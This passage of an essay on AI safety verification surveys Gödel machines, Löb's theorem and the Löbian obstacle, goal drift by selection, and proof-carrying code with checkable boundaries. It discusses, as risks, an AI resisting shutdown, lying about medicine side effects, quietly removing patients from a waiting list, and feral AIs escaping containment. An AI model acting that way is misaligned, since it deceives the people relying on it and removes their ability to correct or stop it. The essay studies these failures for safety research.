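But the premise about modelling concerns brains and other natural systems, not programs. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe every AI that runs on a computer as a set of computable models that turn inputs into outputs deterministically, even a "self-learning" one once its training is over. A trained network is therefore already an exact mathematical model of itself, though people lack a shorter model that they could reason with.

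Their argument is stronger when applied to the world outside the machine. The people, markets and ecosystems that an AI would act on are complex systems in their sense. A proof that the AI "never causes a death" would need a world model that covers them, and even a perfect understanding of the program would not provide that model.

### More complex than which organism?

How an AI system compares in complexity with evolved organisms depends on what one measures. The table gives rough figures for the worm *C. elegans*, a human, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose size OpenAI published.

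| Measure | Worm | Human | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, or file of weights | 25 megabytes | 775 megabytes | 350 gigabytes |
| Cells in the body | 959 | about 30 trillion | none |
| Connections between neurons, or parameters | several thousand | about 100 trillion | 175 billion |

GPT-3 already stored about 450 times as much information as the human genome, while a human brain has several hundred times as many connections as GPT-3. Neither is a fair comparison of complexity, because a living connection changes over time in ways that a single stored number does not, and a genome builds a brain only with the help of a body and an environment. Genome length is a poor measure of complexity even among organisms, since an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person.

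Mathematicians have a more principled measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the thing being measured. No procedure can calculate this length in every case. The R-pentomino's whole history also counts as very simple by this measure, because the rules and five cells are enough to generate it.

A system can have no short description and still have properties that are easy to predict. A list of a billion fair coin tosses, for example, almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list, but we can predict with practical certainty that between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent of the tosses will be heads. So even if a future AI were more complex than any organism on every measure, its builders would still have to ask which of its properties they need to predict.

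### The worm and the smallest cells

Biologists cannot yet predict the behavior of even very simple organisms in detail. Researchers in Cambridge published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can use it to work out what a particular worm will do next. The diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts, and some chemical signals diffuse between cells without using the connections. A Princeton group stimulated the neurons one by one, recorded the responses, and reported in 2023 that the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested.

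Single cells are also hard to predict. In 2012, a team from Stanford University and the J. Craig Venter Institute published a computer model of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. Simulating one cell division took roughly as long as the real division. The model was right about four times in five about which genes the bacterium needed to survive, which is impressive for biology but far too low for verification. In 2016, the Venter Institute made a living bacterium with only 473 genes by removing genes it could live without. The researchers worked by trial and error, so they were able to build the cell without knowing what 149 of its genes were for.

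All this supports the critics, but much of the difficulty comes from measurements that biologists cannot make. The owner of a program can read every bit of it, copy it, and run it again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a worm.

The worm is also predictable in some respects. It nearly always backs away when touched on the head, and every worm grows by almost the same sequence of cell divisions. Biologists learned both facts by watching worms, not by calculating from the genes. Observation can reveal a dependable regularity long before anyone can derive it, but it gives no assurance about conditions that nobody has observed.

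### Shaping without predicting

People turned wolves into dogs without knowing that genes existed. Breeders can even make numerical predictions without a model of how genes work, using the formula *R* = *h*²*S*. Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd average, *h*² (the heritability) is the share of the variation in the herd that comes from inherited differences, and *R* is how far the offspring will exceed the old average. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 1,000 litres a year more than average, and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should give about 300 litres more.

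This doesn't require central control either. The philosopher Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions, many of them unconscious, of thousands of separate breeders.

People can therefore shape what they cannot predict, but this does not refute the critics' full claim that nobody can do so with the confidence the stakes demand. The formula predicts an average, and some dogs in a docile breed still bite. Breeding also has unintended effects, such as bulldogs that struggle to breathe because people wanted flat faces. Breeders can tolerate such results because each mistake affects a few animals and they can try again with the next generation.

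### Designing for analysis

Unlike evolution or a breeder, engineers can reject a design because they cannot understand it. Boudry and Friederich (2024) add in *The Selfish Machine?* that before engineers change an AI, they have some idea, though far from a perfect one, of what the change will do.

An orderly design can make a system much easier to verify. Take a machine with 100 modules, each of which can be in 1,000 states. Together they have 10³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to examine. But suppose that only one module can open a certain valve and that no other module can alter that module. To prove that the valve never opens above a given pressure, one then has to study only that module's 1,000 states and the inputs it can receive. The other 99 modules can do anything, like the pattern inside the wall in Life.

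Loosemore would reply that the intelligence, and therefore the danger, lies in the parts that learn. This doesn't matter for the valve, but it matters a great deal for a requirement such as "gives honest advice", which no single module can enforce because it concerns everything the learned parts produce. The modular approach also assumes that somebody chose the internal layout, but nobody chooses it for a trained network.

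Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that people who know a superintelligence's goals could predict its results without predicting its plans. Someone playing a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's moves but can confidently predict a loss. As the opponent's skill increases, the moves become harder to predict and the outcome becomes easier to predict.

This reasoning depends on knowing the opponent's goal. If an equally skilled opponent secretly wanted to lose, the same reasoning would give the wrong result. With an AI, the builders may be unsure what its goal is.

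Knowing the machine's goal lets an observer predict the result it will work toward, but little about how it will get there. That is harmless in chess, where the rules limit both players to moving pieces on a board. But suppose a hospital gives a very capable AI the goal of shortening its waiting list. Its managers can predict that the list will get shorter, but not whether the AI will arrange more treatment or quietly remove patients from the list.

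A known goal can also support predictions of unwelcome behavior. Even a coffee-fetching robot might have a reason to resist being switched off because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

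### Drift by selection

The chess reply also assumes that the machine's goal stays the same. Some critics expect natural selection to change it. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that AI systems meet all three conditions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between developers will weaken their safety measures, and that the systems that spread furthest will then tend to be selfish. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at people's expense, even if it intends nothing.

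A more radical version of the argument concerns machines that maintain and replace their own hardware without people. Replacement parts are never quite identical to the originals, and any variant that happens to promote its own upkeep will become more common, whatever goal the machines began with. According to the argument, no controller could track all the physical effects of these parts, so the machines would gradually remake their surroundings to suit hardware, which tolerates conditions that would kill people. Supporters expect human extinction within centuries of such machines appearing, though they have not calculated how fast this selection would work.

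Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows what the speed depends on. In its simplest form, the average of a trait *z* changes over one generation by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and the covariance measures how strongly *w* and *z* vary together.

Suppose 1 per cent of the copies of a program have a fault that helps them evade deletion, so that each leaves 1.1 copies for every one that a normal copy leaves. The covariance between having the fault and the number of copies left is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, and the faulty share rises to about 1.1 per cent in one generation. If the advantage persists, faulty copies are the majority after 49 generations and exceed 99 per cent after 97, which software can get through quickly.

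If every copy is identical, however, the covariance is zero and selection has no effect, even over a million generations. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) uses the equation to question whether selection would operate among machines that copy themselves with digital accuracy. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, has suggested encrypting such a machine's copying instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles all of them. A faulty copy would then be useless instead of slightly different.

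Exact copying doesn't protect a system that changes itself on purpose. Boudry and Friederich say it is unclear whether variation among AIs will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes, and a self-modifying system will make many deliberate changes. A sound gate that every successor has to pass can still hold one property constant, so that selection has no variation in that property to act on. This doesn't require the controller to foresee every effect a successor has on the world, although the radical argument supposes that it does. But selection can still act on everything the specification leaves out, and on any machine that bypasses the gate.

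Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks differently, arguing that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum and that what selection produces depends on who does the selecting. People currently decide which AI systems to keep and copy, and they mostly want obedient ones, so the process resembles animal domestication. Features also spread between unrelated systems, and engineers replace whole designs at once, which weakens the analogy with natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger human societies.

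The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that people breed AI for intelligence, which reduces the advantage that lets them control it. They also warn that imperfect containment selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves. The point about containment seems to me stronger than his reply, and he largely accepts it for feral systems, where he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

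### When surprise is dangerous

A hypothetical sealed machine designs medicines. Nobody can predict which molecule it will propose next, and if anyone could, there would be little reason to build it. Its owners might require it to send designs to only one laboratory. If the hardware allows no other connection, the machine will meet that requirement whichever molecule it proposes, even after it rewrites its methods, as long as it cannot rewire itself.

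They might also require that none of the machine's medicines harm a patient. Even if they understood the machine completely, they could not fully predict how a human body would respond to a medicine. The laboratory would therefore have to test each one, as it does with medicines that chemists design.

The machine's goals don't affect where it can send a design, but they matter a great deal if the laboratory relies on its description of the side effects, because a machine with the wrong goal could describe a thousand medicines honestly and lie about the next. To trust those descriptions, the owners need to know something about the learned parts themselves, where Loosemore expected the complexity to be.

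## The view that a system can prove each change to itself safe

Builders who cannot predict what an AI will become might still have reason to trust it if it makes only changes to itself that it has first proved safe. They would need to understand only the first version and its standard of proof. Yudkowsky (2006) sketched this idea in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008.

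He answered the objection that an AI could rewrite away any constraint much as Sotala did. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. But an AI might also damage its goals by mistake while trying to improve something else, and he proposed using proof to prevent that.

Yudkowsky's model was the way engineers check computer chips. A company cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so its engineers try to prove the design correct beforehand. Nobody can reliably read a proof of ten billion steps, and the theorem-proving programs of 2006 could not find one unaided, because the number of possible steps to try grows exponentially. So an engineer chooses the intermediate results, a complicated program fills in the steps between them, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might do the engineer's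 part too, and so keep its goals stable through many changes. He offered this as one possible way and did not work it out.

Yudkowsky and colleagues explained in 2010 why self-modification might need a higher standard than other actions. If an AI's plan fails in the outside world, the AI can correct its beliefs and try again, but a bad change to its own code could ruin the part that would have noticed the mistake.

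### A million chances to go wrong

If each change has an independent probability *p* of causing disaster, the chance of surviving *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a million changes at one in a million each, this is e⁻¹, the 37 per cent given earlier. At one in 100,000 each, it is about one in 22,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, the AI would have to keep the risk of each one to about one in a hundred million. A tester would need some 300 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent sure of a rate that low, and every change produces a new program to test.

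These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose every change goes through the same checker, which has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fault, and only this fault could let a disaster through. The risk for the whole series is then at most one in a million, however long the series is.

Proof is valuable here mainly because it replaces the separate risk of each change with one risk shared by all of them. Every proof relies on the same axioms, checker and kind of hardware, so if those are sound, the risk does not grow with the number of proofs.

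Nobody has a good reason to put the chance of a wrong axiom as low as one in a million. If the builders think there is a 5 per cent chance that they have misdescribed the hardware or misdefined harm, the risk for the whole series of changes could be as high as 5 per cent, and further proofs from the same axioms would not reduce it. If a false axiom makes some bad changes look good, an AI that searches hard for improvements is also quite likely to find one of them.

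Chips do make occasional random errors, but these remain independent, so engineers can guard against them with redundancy. If a computer gives the wrong verdict on one check in a million, running each check on three computers and following the majority reduces the error rate to about three in a trillion. Over a million changes, the chance of even one wrong majority verdict is about three in a million. Treating the chip as deterministic is therefore reasonable, and much easier to defend than the axioms about the outside world.

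The total risk can also stay small without proof if the risk of each change falls quickly. If the first change carries a 1 per cent risk and each later change carries a tenth of the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds about 1.1 per cent, however many changes are made. An AI might achieve this if each change made it much better at judging the next, but its builders would need evidence that its judgement was improving that fast.

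### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already given a detailed design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only once it proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose best-known theorems use formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, and any ordinary learning program will do for this. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole machine. It reasons from axioms, which it may assume without proof, and which describe:

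- how each instruction changes the contents of the machine's memory;
- what the memory holds at the start, including the machine's own code;
- what the builders know about the environment, for example that it follows one of a given set of probability distributions;
- which events and actions bring rewards or costs, including the cost of computing time;
- the utility function, which is usually the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life;
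- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

A machine can hold a complete description of its own code without an infinite regress, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

A rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique, which writes a proof one line at a time. It can only copy an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record what the machine's memory currently holds. It therefore cannot write a false line unless an axiom is false.
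2. The proof technique also writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem". This must state that starting the candidate at a particular time *t*₁ gives a higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is and searching on.
4. If there is still time, the machine waits for *t*₁ and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms.

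The candidate may even replace the utility function, but only if the old utility function rates the replacement as an improvement.

The searcher has no way to determine in advance which proof techniques will finish, so it divides its time among them in rounds. Each technique has a probability *P*, which is higher for shorter techniques, and in round *i* the searcher runs it for up to 2ⁱ × *P* steps. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. Schmidhuber proved that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest technique would need on its own.

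The constant, however, is roughly 1/*P*, which is around 10³⁰ for a technique that takes 100 bits to write down, about as much as a dozen characters of text. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could need 40,000 years to reach that technique's first step. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it has to find the first speed-up with the original, slow searcher.

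### What "optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the narrow sense that making it has a higher expected reward than continuing to search for another. Suppose a machine will run for 100 hours and earns one unit of reward an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn two units an hour but end the search, for a total of 200. If it can expect ten more hours of searching to produce a rewrite that earns three units an hour, waiting would earn 10 + 270 = 280. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. But a version of the first rewrite that lets the search continue would earn 20 + 270 = 290, so the machine could adopt that version immediately.

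A rewrite is optimal if the machine does better by making it now than by waiting for another. Optimality here depends on the machine's utility function, axioms and original searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. A far better program may exist that the machine never examines or cannot prove to be better.

The theorem also assures safety only to the extent that the utility function specifies it. If that function rewards the wrong thing, every proven rewrite will make the machine better at getting it. Schmidhuber mentions that in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever brings the most reward, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

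A target theorem concerns future rewards, so its proof usually needs facts about the outside world. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which of two expected utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, it might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its own routines is worth the brief time the change takes. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and remarks that people could not do much about such improvements either. I don't find that convincing, because people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out, and machine learning has made most of its progress that way.

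### How far anyone has got

Ten years later, there was still no working Gödel machine. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), which Schmidhuber co-wrote with Bas Steunebrink and others, confirmed this and proposed a different architecture that avoids the intractable parts.

Steunebrink was trying to build a Gödel machine when MIRI interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had finished a foundation called Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change their own code and memory. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On a desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself.

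He was still working on a description of Sleight's rules of operation that a program inside Sleight could use in proofs. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle code that has limited resources, runs while they reason about it, and includes the theorem prover itself. He doubted that anyone could just start such a machine and wait for results. Its builders might have to spend a lot of time interacting with, testing and correcting it, as parents do with children.

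No one seems to have built a complete Gödel machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proofs with tests of its changes, and the Statistical Gödel Machine uses a statistical test.

### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber considered the worry that a later change might be destructive even if the first one was good. He answered that the machine makes the first change only after proving it useful for all the changes that follow from it. This proof requires the machine to reason about proofs it has not yet found, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits such reasoning.

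Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □*P* for the statement "*T* proves *P*". Anyone who relies on *T* believes □*P* → *P*, which says that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. It would be natural for *T* to prove this too, for every *P*. Löb's theorem says otherwise:

If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

In other words, *T* can establish that its proofs of *P* are reliable only when it can prove *P* anyway.

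A short proof uses Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and let *T*\* be *T* with the added axiom that *P* is false. Then *T*\* proves that □*P* is false, which means that *T* does not prove *P*. *T*\* also proves that if *T* does not prove *P*, adding "*P* is false" to *T* cannot cause a contradiction. So *T*\* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Therefore "*P* is false" contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *P*.

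If *T* proved □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. From that it could prove anything, including that every possible change is safe.

### Why a machine cannot vouch for its equal

Suppose that machine A takes an action only if *T* proves the action safe. It is considering whether to build machine B, which is faster and cleverer but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. A person would probably approve, on the grounds that B will only ever do what it has proved safe. For A to reach the same conclusion, it would have to prove three lines in *T*:

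1. If B takes an action, then *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, if B takes an action, the action is safe.

A can prove the first line by analysing B's code. The second line is □*P* → *P*, where *P* stands for "the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions that *T* already proves safe. So A would have to check each of B's possible actions in advance, which is hopeless if B is cleverer than A.

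Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which go on to do the same.

Because of this obstacle, A will not build B even if B is perfectly safe. The immediate effect is that A cannot improve itself much. Danger arises only if its designers get impatient and relax the standard.

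MIRI's researchers later pointed out that the Gödel machine has the same problem. It arises even in Schmidhuber's easy case, a faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is useful only if the things they prove are true, and the machine cannot establish that in general about its own theory. It therefore cannot justify the change in the obvious way, though it might find another.

The gated bank program avoids the obstacle because people, not the program, decided to rely on the gate's checker. The program can replace that checker with a faster one if it proves that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would have rejected. This is an ordinary claim about two programs, and proving it does not require proving in *T* that *T* is reliable. The obstacle returns if the program tries to adopt a checker that accepts new kinds of proof, or a successor whose safety it can justify only on the grounds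 that the successor reasons well.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

A simple repair uses a series of theories. Let *T*₀ be *T*, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. A machine that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. But each successor is logically weaker than the one before, and the last, which uses *T*₀, cannot approve any successor in this way, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a better solution.

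That loss may matter very little in practice. The designers could start at number 10¹⁰⁰, which is easy to write down, and a machine that made a million changes would never come near the end. Every theory in the series also proves everything that *T*₀ proves, so no successor would lose the ordinary mathematics it needs to check code. But the series helps only with successors that use one of its theories. A successor that adopted new assumptions after learning something about the world would need a different justification.

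Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions in which an agent can approve an endless line of successors without getting weaker. One replaces the 100 with an unspecified number, so the countdown has no visible end. They said these constructions only partly solved the underlying puzzles. They extended the work to environments that the agent knows only in part and, very crudely, to probabilities, but left open what rule a self-modifying agent with uncertain beliefs should follow.

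Too much trust in successors causes trouble too. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", also from 2013, a machine must make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's version. Today's machine reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will, so it can safely wait. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. A good repair must therefore let a machine trust its successors without letting it put off the job forever.

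*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent than it is. Fallenstein and Soares named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that writers cannot work out what characters cleverer than themselves would do. The usual theory of rational choice is little help, because it requires the agent to calculate the consequences of each possible action, including what its successor would do, and an agent that could do that would already be as clever as its successor. Formal proof lets an agent reason about everything a successor might do without listing each possibility, so Fallenstein and Soares considered it the best model available, though they thought it unlikely that real machines would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The report clarifies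 the problem and reviews the partial repairs, but does not solve it.

Löb's theorem still matters for real machines, which have limited time and memory. For any fixed length limit, such as 1,000 symbols, *T* can prove "if *P* has a proof shorter than this, then *P* is true" by checking every possible proof within the limit and either finding a proof of *P* or finding none. But with an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to check. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the length of proofs does not provide a general way to avoid the problem with little computation.

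Löb's theorem prevents agents from trusting their own theory completely, but it also lets them reach some conclusions about each other. Critch used it to show that programs able to write proofs about one another can cooperate in games where each would gain by cheating.

### Betting on one's own future beliefs

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Critch and other MIRI researchers (2016), describes an algorithm that uses probability instead of proof. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes more. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a bet on a statement with a probability of 0.7 costs 70 pence and pays a pound if the statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

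This condition produces a form of self-trust. Suppose the algorithm expects to give a statement a probability of 90 per cent tomorrow but prices it at 60 pence today. A trader could buy today, sell tomorrow for about 90 pence, and repeat this whenever the pattern occurred. To prevent that, the algorithm has to learn to keep today's price close to the price it expects tomorrow. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm is never completely confident in its later beliefs.

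Logical induction has serious gaps as an answer to the problem of self-modification. It guarantees good behaviour in the long run, but puts no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It deals with beliefs and doesn't specify how an agent should choose actions. The algorithm also learns to trust later stages of its own calculation, whereas a self-improving AI would need to judge a successor with a new design. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of notes on the subject, still found no fully satisfactory solution in 2026.

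### Whether the machine would want to keep its goals

A reliable method of proof is no use if the machine has a reason to change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), examines when a machine would have such a reason. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to replace its goal of a clean house with a goal that any house satisfies. If it evaluates the future by the goal it will have then, it will make the swap, because it would always succeed afterwards. If it evaluates the future by its present goal but fails to predict that a new goal would change how it acts, it may make the swap by accident. If it uses its present goal and predicts the change, it will keep cleaning.

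Everitt and colleagues proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless for the last of these robots but not for the other two. This supports the argument about the murder pill, but only for an agent that always finds the best action. Such an agent would also preserve its goal whether that goal is good or bad.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They found that the damage from slightly wrong values, a slightly wrong model of the world, or the wrong discount rate does not grow over time. But if the agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, its performance can deteriorate exponentially.

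Discounting can loosen an agent's standard over a series of changes, even if no single change breaks the agent's rule. Suppose an agent accepts any choice that loses it no more than one unit, and counts a loss in the next period at 90 per cent of its size. It might build a successor that accepts losses of 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, because a loss of that size in the next period counts as only one unit today. The successor can relax the standard by the same factor, and after 22 such changes the agent accepts losses about ten times as large as at the start. Checking every successor against the original standard, instead of the previous version's, would prevent this particular drift.

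### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had reservations about proof, but he designed a system meant to keep its goals while changing almost everything else. In GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, one part searches for new programs to run the system. A second part, trained on a record of past events, predicts the results of running each candidate. A tester uses those predictions to score the candidates against the system's goal, and the best one takes over. The system can also replace the searcher and the predictor, but the tester and the part that evaluates the goal stay fixed.

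GOLEM is therefore a kind of gate that relies on prediction, whereas the Gödel machine relies on proof. Goertzel argued informally that such a system would probably keep its original goal. He thought it impractical because of the computation it would need. The system has to search a vast number of possible programs and simulate the consequences of each in enough detail to score it. Its reliability also depends on the predictor, and a predictor trained on past events may be wrong about a program that does something new.

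### The charge that these agents are unlike real ones

Machine-learning researchers objected to MIRI's programme when the 2013 papers came out. They argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough to make plans, without using formal proofs, and that ordinary learning is already a kind of self-modification. They also argued that any one model of an advanced AI was unlikely to be relevant, since nobody knew what such a system would look like.

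Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that a system of formal symbols is a poor model of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and that the difficulty goes away in a better model. Such an agent can compare its conclusions with what happens, but it learns only about the actions it has taken. A safety proof is meant to rule out some actions before anyone takes them.

Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, thinks the obstacle distracted MIRI from getting stronger positive results. In his opinion, a system's inability to prove its own theory consistent deserves no special treatment, since wrong assumptions and faulty tools also keep proofs from giving certainty. He would rather make changes gradually. A system could run a new component slowly at first, or install it in only a few copies, while some older copies stay unchanged. He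 shares de Garis's worry that once a superintelligent process is running, even as a test, it may already be too late.

I think Bukatin is largely right about priorities. People already have to accept some theory without proof. If they also choose a fixed checker that uses this theory, they can approve a very long series of changes without solving the Löbian obstacle. With the AI systems of 2026, harder problems arise before that obstacle does. Nobody can write down the required property for most purposes, or prove much about how a large trained network will behave, so these systems have no safety proofs that could be extended to a successor.

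The defence of the programme is that it was never meant as a blueprint. MIRI's papers cited Löb's theorem so often that Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to it for puzzled readers. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes his explanation that the theorem illustrates what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, which helps researchers prove things in simplified problems. A precise model also lets researchers identify exactly how an idea fails. Before 2013, "the AI will only build successors it has proved safe" sounded like a complete plan, and few people would have guessed that its simplest version prevents a machine from approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

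A similar problem arises for systems that do not use formal logic. If a language model approves its successor because the two judge things alike, its approval adds little evidence that the successor is safe, for the same reason that a panel of AI judges with shared blind spots adds little. This is the ordinary problem with asking somebody to confirm their own reliability. Löb's theorem does not prove it, because a language model is not a formal theory.

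MIRI moved away from this work. From 2017 it put much of its effort into other, mostly private research, and at the end of 2020 it reported that this research had not gone as well as it had hoped. In 2024 it gave priority to policy and to warning the public, and parted with the team that worked on the theory of agents, because it no longer expected such research to succeed in time. That judgement about the speed of AI development does not affect the mathematical results.

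### Trust in successors since 2025

A few people still work on the theory. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, extends a 2025 result about when an agent has no reason to modify itself. The original result assumes that the agent knows which action its future self will consider best. In the notes, the agent can be wrong about this by up to an amount ε, and no self-modification can then look more than ε better than staying the same. The error has a milder effect here than the exponential decline that Tětek and colleagues found, although the two models differ. The agent would still have to reduce ε towards zero as it learned, for every modification available to it, and the notes do not show that it can.

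Most recent research on successors concerns language-model agents and relies on evidence instead of theorems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reviews this research. Pu, Gao and colleagues distinguish between the evidence needed to trust a single update, the effects that later versions inherit from it, and a change to the procedure that makes the updates. Changing that procedure is the nearest practical equivalent of replacing the gate, and they warn that it may invalidate earlier verification. They found that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures mostly measure capability gains. Far fewer also measure whether the system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still correct it.

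## The view that only a checkable boundary needs proof

Löb's theorem limits a machine that has to prove its successor's reasoning sound, but not someone who only checks the successor's work. Several researchers therefore propose to leave the AI itself unexplained. It can be a huge neural network that rewrites itself every hour, as long as each program, design or command it produces comes with a proof, and none takes effect until a small, fixed checker has accepted its proof.

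### Proof-carrying code

The arrangement comes from work on operating systems. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) describes a way for a kernel, the core program that controls a computer, to safely run code from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program sends it with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) points out that this requires no cryptography or outside authority, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why.

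Suppose the policy lets a program read only memory cells 0 to 99. The program takes a number *k* from a user, stops if *k* is below 0 or above 99, and otherwise reads cell *k*. The kernel derives from the code a statement that, if true, guarantees the program is safe: if *k* is neither below 0 nor above 99, then *k* lies between 0 and 99. The proof takes one line. If an attacker later deletes the test from the program, the kernel derives a different statement, that every number lies between 0 and 99. This statement is false, so neither the old proof nor any other can prove it.

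The sender has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but they could quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, if there are 20 plausible next steps at every line, a 50-line proof is one of about 10⁶⁵ possible paths, but a checker only has to read 50 lines. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics. Its checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

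A very long proof can take a long time to check, and some true statements have no short proof. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a hostile superintelligence gains nothing here from being persuasive.

### Devices that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this from programs to machinery through "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device may act. A graphics chip would run only code that carries a proof, and a drone would not take off or a DNA synthesiser start without one. Terrorists who wanted to make and spread a virus would need to defeat the design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drones. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

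Under this scheme, AI could discover the methods, write the code and find the proofs, but it could not write the checker. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them spot omissions. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy will mostly be ordinary verified programs, some of them extracted from trained networks.

Both men joined a larger group that proposed a more general version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier supplies a proof that the AI's outputs meet the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that they don't.

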